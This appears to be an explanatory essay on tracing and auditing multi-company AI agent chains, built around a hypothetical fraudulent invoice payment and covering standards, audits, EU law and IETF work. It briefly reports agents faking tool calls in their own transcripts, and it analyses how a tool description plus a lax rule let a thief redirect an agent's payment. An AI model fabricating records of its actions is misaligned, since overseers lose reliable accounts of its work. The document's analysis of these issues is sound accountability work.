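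The trace identifier is meant to connect the buyer's records with the payment company's, but Trace Context, the usual web standard for such identifiers, lets a company discard an incoming identifier and start a new trace. Companies do this at the entrance to their networks to stop outsiders from feeding false identifiers into their monitoring systems. The two sets of records then stay linked only if the payment company records the old identifier beside the new one.

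An unbroken trace would show that two log entries belong to the same piece of work, but still not who authorised the work or whether someone had withdrawn that authority in the meantime. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore propose extending Trace Context to carry identity, delegation and the current state of authorisation. In their architecture, the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep separate records under a shared identifier. There are four types of record, covering conversations and approvals, actions, delegations, and every change in what the agent may do.

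Each service would record the request it received, regardless of what the agent reported sending. That would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where some agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts. A record of an action can also include attestation evidence about the machine that produced it, or a note that this evidence is unavailable, so an auditor would know which records lack it.

Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match records by time and content. The payment is easy to find because few transfers of €18,400 left the buyer's account that morning, but the filing agent's work is harder to identify. If the agent makes 40 model requests a minute and the two companies' clocks could differ by up to half a minute in either direction, about 40 requests could match the time of the handoff.

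Two companies can also disagree about what counts as one payment. Suppose the payment company rejects the agent's first attempt and accepts the second. The buyer logs one payment with two attempts, while the payment company logs two requests with different references. An auditor who follows the first reference finds a rejection and may conclude that no money moved. Case shows that such an undeclared difference can persist even when every record is correct.

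### Relying on suppliers' audit reports

Most companies ask each supplier for a report from its own auditor, usually a SOC 2 report, and file it instead of auditing the supplier themselves. This works well for a simple service such as data storage but badly for a chain of agents, because every report can omit the same check on the assumption that another company does it.

When a company in a SOC 2 report depends on another company, its accountant can use the "carve-out" method, excluding the other company's controls and stating what the accountant assumed about them. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. The payment company's report might require customers to confirm that payment instructions are genuine, and the bookkeeping firm's might require clients to send only valid receipts. The buyer could collect clean reports from all its suppliers and still have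 no evidence that anyone had checked the thief's account number, because every supplier assumed that the buyer had done so.

The payment company's report may also end too early to cover Tuesday, for example if it covers the year to the end of June and Tuesday fell in October. The company may offer a "bridge letter", in which its managers state that nothing important has changed since June, but no accountant has tested that statement.

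The sampling also stays within one company. An accountant who tests 25 payments at the payment company may find that every token was valid and every transfer correct. A more useful test would follow the same payments from the supplier's email through the memory lookup and the transfer to the filed receipt. An "inclusive" SOC 2 report can also cover a supplier's controls, but the supplier has to agree and has to be known in advance, and the purchasing agent might have found the filing agent through an agent card on the morning of the payment.

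An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't fill the gap, because it covers one organisation's management of AI.

### Harm from a combination

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that audits of separate parts can miss harm from "compositions no single party designed". Their example is an agent whose skills each passed a safety review but together break a regulation. Here, the payment company's new tool description tells the model to pay the account on the latest invoice, which is reasonable for customers whose staff confirm every payment. The buyer's rule that payments under €20,000 need no confirmation is tolerable if the tool pays only the account on file. Together, the tool description and the rule let anyone who can send a convincing invoice collect up to €20,000.

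Hu and colleagues want to measure how much each party contributed. For a party p, the measure is

κ(p) = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | the same events without p's contribution)

Suppose the auditor replays Tuesday's events and the agent pays the thief in 90% of runs. With the old tool description, it does so in 10%. With the new description and a person confirming the payment, it pays the thief in 20%. The payment company's contribution is then 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) and the buyer's is 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2). These add up to more than 1 because either company could have prevented most of the thefts.

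Hu and colleagues make responsibility proportional to this contribution, but only for parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If both companies could have foreseen it and no one else shares responsibility, the payment company bears 53% and the buyer 47%. The framework also allows a share for institutions, such as regulators and certifiers, that could have closed the gap but didn't, though its equations don't determine how large that share should be.

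The measure fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent had also passed the thief's account number to the purchasing agent, which saved it in memory. If the purchasing agent would pay the thief in 90% of runs with either the false memory or the new description, removing only one doesn't change that rate, so both the bookkeeping firm and the payment company score zero. The rule that no foreseeable contributor may escape responsibility doesn't help, because it applies only to parties that score above zero.

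An auditor could solve this by removing causes in combination, but six parties make 64 combinations to test. At 50 runs each, that is 3,200 replays, and every company would have to supply its part of Tuesday's configuration.

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether monitors could be trained to recognise partway through a run that an agent was likely to fail. All of the trained monitors beat random guessing on four benchmarks. In one benchmark of simulated websites, a badly chosen search query appeared about a quarter of the way through and was associated with a 51% risk of failure. The researchers hold the developer of the agent's skill responsible for that query, and the platform operator responsible for a detour to an outside search engine. These assignments are their own interpretation, because the monitors estimated the chance of failure and didn't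 measure any company's contribution to it.

The diagnosis still holds, because separate audits of the payment company and the buyer could both be correct and still miss the combination that caused the loss.

### Why nobody has joined the records

The most important cause is probably that nobody has authority over the whole chain. The buyer can ask the payment company to keep its trace identifiers, but a small customer usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. The buyer can't ask anything of the bookkeeping firm's model provider. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the same gap in AI supply chains generally, where harm can come from effects that are not broadly visible or controllable. The Internet-Draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that a company receiving a request from another company's agent has to judge authority that the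 other company issued, usually without a prior agreement between them.

The incentives make this worse. Hu and colleagues point out that testing how agents and skills behave in combination benefits everyone in an open market, but whoever does the testing pays for it. Unless testing is required, each company's cheapest choice is to do none. When something goes wrong, the parties have reason to blame one another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists such blame-shifting, along with supply chains that cross organisations, among the conditions that prevent accountability.

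Outsiders rarely get enough access to settle these disputes. METR saw OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI invited it, but OpenAI set the dates and subjects. The bearings supplier's auditor has no invitation from the buyer, let alone from the buyer's model provider.

Confidentiality is an obstacle to pooling whole logs, since the bookkeeping firm's records contain other clients' business. Even exchanging less carries the privacy risk that Flanagan warns about, since services could use the information to connect a person's activities. But companies can trace a transaction without opening their files to one another. Banks do this with a unique reference, required on the Swift network since 2018, that stays with a payment from bank to bank. Confidentiality therefore better explains why the buyer and its suppliers don't share their logs than why they don't share a reference number.

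There are also too few incidents with agreed causes, especially outside AI developers' own tests. This shortage partly follows from the other problems, because when records don't connect, investigators can't agree on what happened. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes auditing a harmful event instead of a whole system, points out that current safety rules are written on the assumption that someone can reconstruct the incident.

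### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, detect substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works. The article doesn't require tampering to be detectable, so an ordinary file that an administrator can edit could satisfy its wording. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give such a log a low evidence grade.

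Other articles require the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In a chain of agents, each company is therefore responsible only for its own fragment of the logs. Article 25 goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Such a contract could include a shared identifier, but the article doesn't require one, and it gives outside victims no access.

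None of this is likely to cover the buyer, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The same software would be covered if the buyer used it to screen job applicants. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028.

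Lawsuits could also create a demand for records, but a weak one. Part of Hu and colleagues' legal argument concerns the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. But it compensates people for injury and damage to private property, so a company could not use it to recover money paid to a thief. The buyer would have to rely mainly on its contracts.

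A court would also have to divide the loss. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes how hard it is to prove each party's share when different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it. One approach it discusses comes from US law on cleaning up polluted land, with each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Another is a common fund like the one for vaccine injuries in the US, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements without an official finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund would compensate the buyer sooner, but the pollution approach would help auditors more because a company that has to disprove its liability has a reason to keep its records.

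### The logging standards

Article 12 of the AI Act says little about what a log should contain, and two standards are supposed to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common capabilities and an information model for recording events. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on this technical foundation and connects it to the Act, so that companies following prEN 18229-1 can be presumed to comply.

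Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June. The international standard had just reached its final-draft stage, and its listing as a European standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gave June 2027 as the forecast publication date. The European logging standard went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as its forecast publication date. If the logging standard is published on that day, companies will have about six months before the first deadline in December.

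The European draft could strengthen Article 12. The table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a section on log protection, life-cycle coverage and privacy, and others on reassessing which events to log and helping deployers monitor the system. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, says the draft separates changes inside the system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment.

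The standard still applies to individual AI systems, and it is written mainly for organisations that put such systems on the market or into service. A payment company that offers a tool to other companies' agents may do neither. The standard could require the purchasing agent to log the handoff to the bookkeeping firm, but that wouldn't oblige the firm to record the same identifier.

### The IETF's AUDIT session

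The work closest to filling this gap is happening at the IETF. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request for an IETF session on forming a working group. According to the request, logs, tracing systems and authorisation frameworks each capture part of an agent's behaviour, but companies have no interoperable way to connect a user's intent with the delegations, permissions and actions that follow.

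The draft charter that Kuehlewind and Birkholz circulated that month proposed four products: an architecture, data models for audit records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. The group would not write auditing policies or compliance frameworks. If the group succeeded, the buyer and the bookkeeping firm could exchange and read each other's records, but someone else would have to decide which records they must keep and who may see them.

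The IETF declined the request on 6 July but took up the subject in a session of about 90 minutes at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda barred presentations of proposed solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter. Speakers were to cover an ordinary user's needs, a company that lets agents set up cloud services, and the auditing of speech and text. Flanagan's account of the meeting, published on 1 December, mentions the session but reports no decision. Such a session can't create a working group by itself, because the IETF's steering group has to approve the charter.

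In a reply to the group's draft charter, Sweeney, an engineer, asked how a delegation chain should work when one step uses a cookie, an API key or a company's own session token instead of OAuth. Shared API keys are still common among agents, so a standard that handled only OAuth would leave breaks in many real chains.

The underlying protocols are unsettled too. In July the IETF held a session in Vienna on forming a working group for communication between agents. According to the draft record, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), the show of hands there was not binding, and any consensus still needed confirmation on the mailing list. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) writes that new groups and specifications seem to appear almost weekly, but finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C, which develops web standards,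 than one might expect. Buyers therefore face less of a problem with competing versions of the same standard than with different committees each writing a different part.

### What carmakers already have to do

Cars also contain software and electronics from many companies, and regulators didn't wait for those companies to agree on a single log. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet through its entertainment system, which one company had built and another had connected to a mobile network. They published their method, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The car industry thus had a public incident that involved several suppliers and had a cause nobody seriously disputed. There have been few, if any, such incidents with agents.

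Under UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), which applies in the EU and several other markets, a vehicle type must meet cybersecurity requirements to be approved. The manufacturer must show an authority how it manages risks from its suppliers, monitor its vehicles for attacks and be able to analyse attacks forensically. It must also report to the authority at least once a year, and the certificate for its management system lasts no more than three years. Much of the method comes from the standard ISO/SAE 21434, under which a manufacturer and a supplier agree in writing who will do each piece of security work, including responding to flaws found later.

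These rules trace risks and responsibilities across suppliers, but they don't provide a common identifier for following one message through every company's records. Copying them therefore wouldn't be enough to reconstruct Tuesday's payment. Their main advantage is that one company is responsible for the finished vehicle and can lose its right to sell it.

It is less obvious who should have that role for agents. A carmaker chooses its parts before approval and buys enough of them to set terms for its suppliers. The pump manufacturer does neither, and its agent can find a new partner during a task. A regulator might do better to put the duty on the company that sells the agent or on the payment company, because either could refuse to connect to services that don't keep proper records.

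*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also draws on the car and aircraft industries, and proposes a reusable framework for agents modelled on those industries' graded certification. Grading would allow stricter requirements for the buyer's payments than for its meeting notes.

### The case for waiting

Some of the evidence supports delaying new rules. MCP dropped its protocol-level sessions in July, so a rule from the spring requiring an MCP session number in every log would already be out of date. Making version 1.0 of Microsoft's draft log format compulsory would have written its unprotected approver field into law. Early rules can also favour large companies, which can more easily pay for new logging systems and help write the standards.

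Hu and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that lack of trust holds agents back more than record-keeping would. That may be true of the market as a whole, but by their own reasoning about incentives, a single company would pay for its records and share the resulting trust with its competitors. Their argument therefore supports requiring all companies to keep records more than it answers one company's concern about cost.

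There is a strong case for waiting to fix a message format, but little reason to delay requiring companies to record certain facts. Whatever protocol the buyer uses next year, an auditor will need to know which account received the money, who approved the payment, which model version was used, and what identifier the next company in the chain used for the same job. A rule could require companies to keep this information for longer than ordinary payment terms and leave the format to the IETF. If the requirement waits for a standard, some records will be lost permanently, such as those a model provider deletes on day 30.

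One easily observed sign of progress would be the IETF approving a charter for AUDIT, followed by two unrelated companies showing that each can read the other's records. The final European logging standard could also require a record of every handoff between organisations, and SOC 2 reports could start to include tests that follow transactions into a customer's agent. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that the Linux Foundation has already introduced TRACE, an open standard for hardware-attested evidence of what an agent ran. Attested records from one company would strengthen its part of the chain, but they would have to carry an identifier that the other companies also keep.

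The most convincing sign would come from an experiment in which six companies with different software send 100 dummy payments through their agents, half of them containing errors planted at different companies. Sixty days later, an outside auditor would use only the records the companies normally keep to try to identify who authorised each payment and where each error began. The organisers could then repeat the experiment with one company refusing to cooperate, which is closer to what the buyer should expect after a theft.
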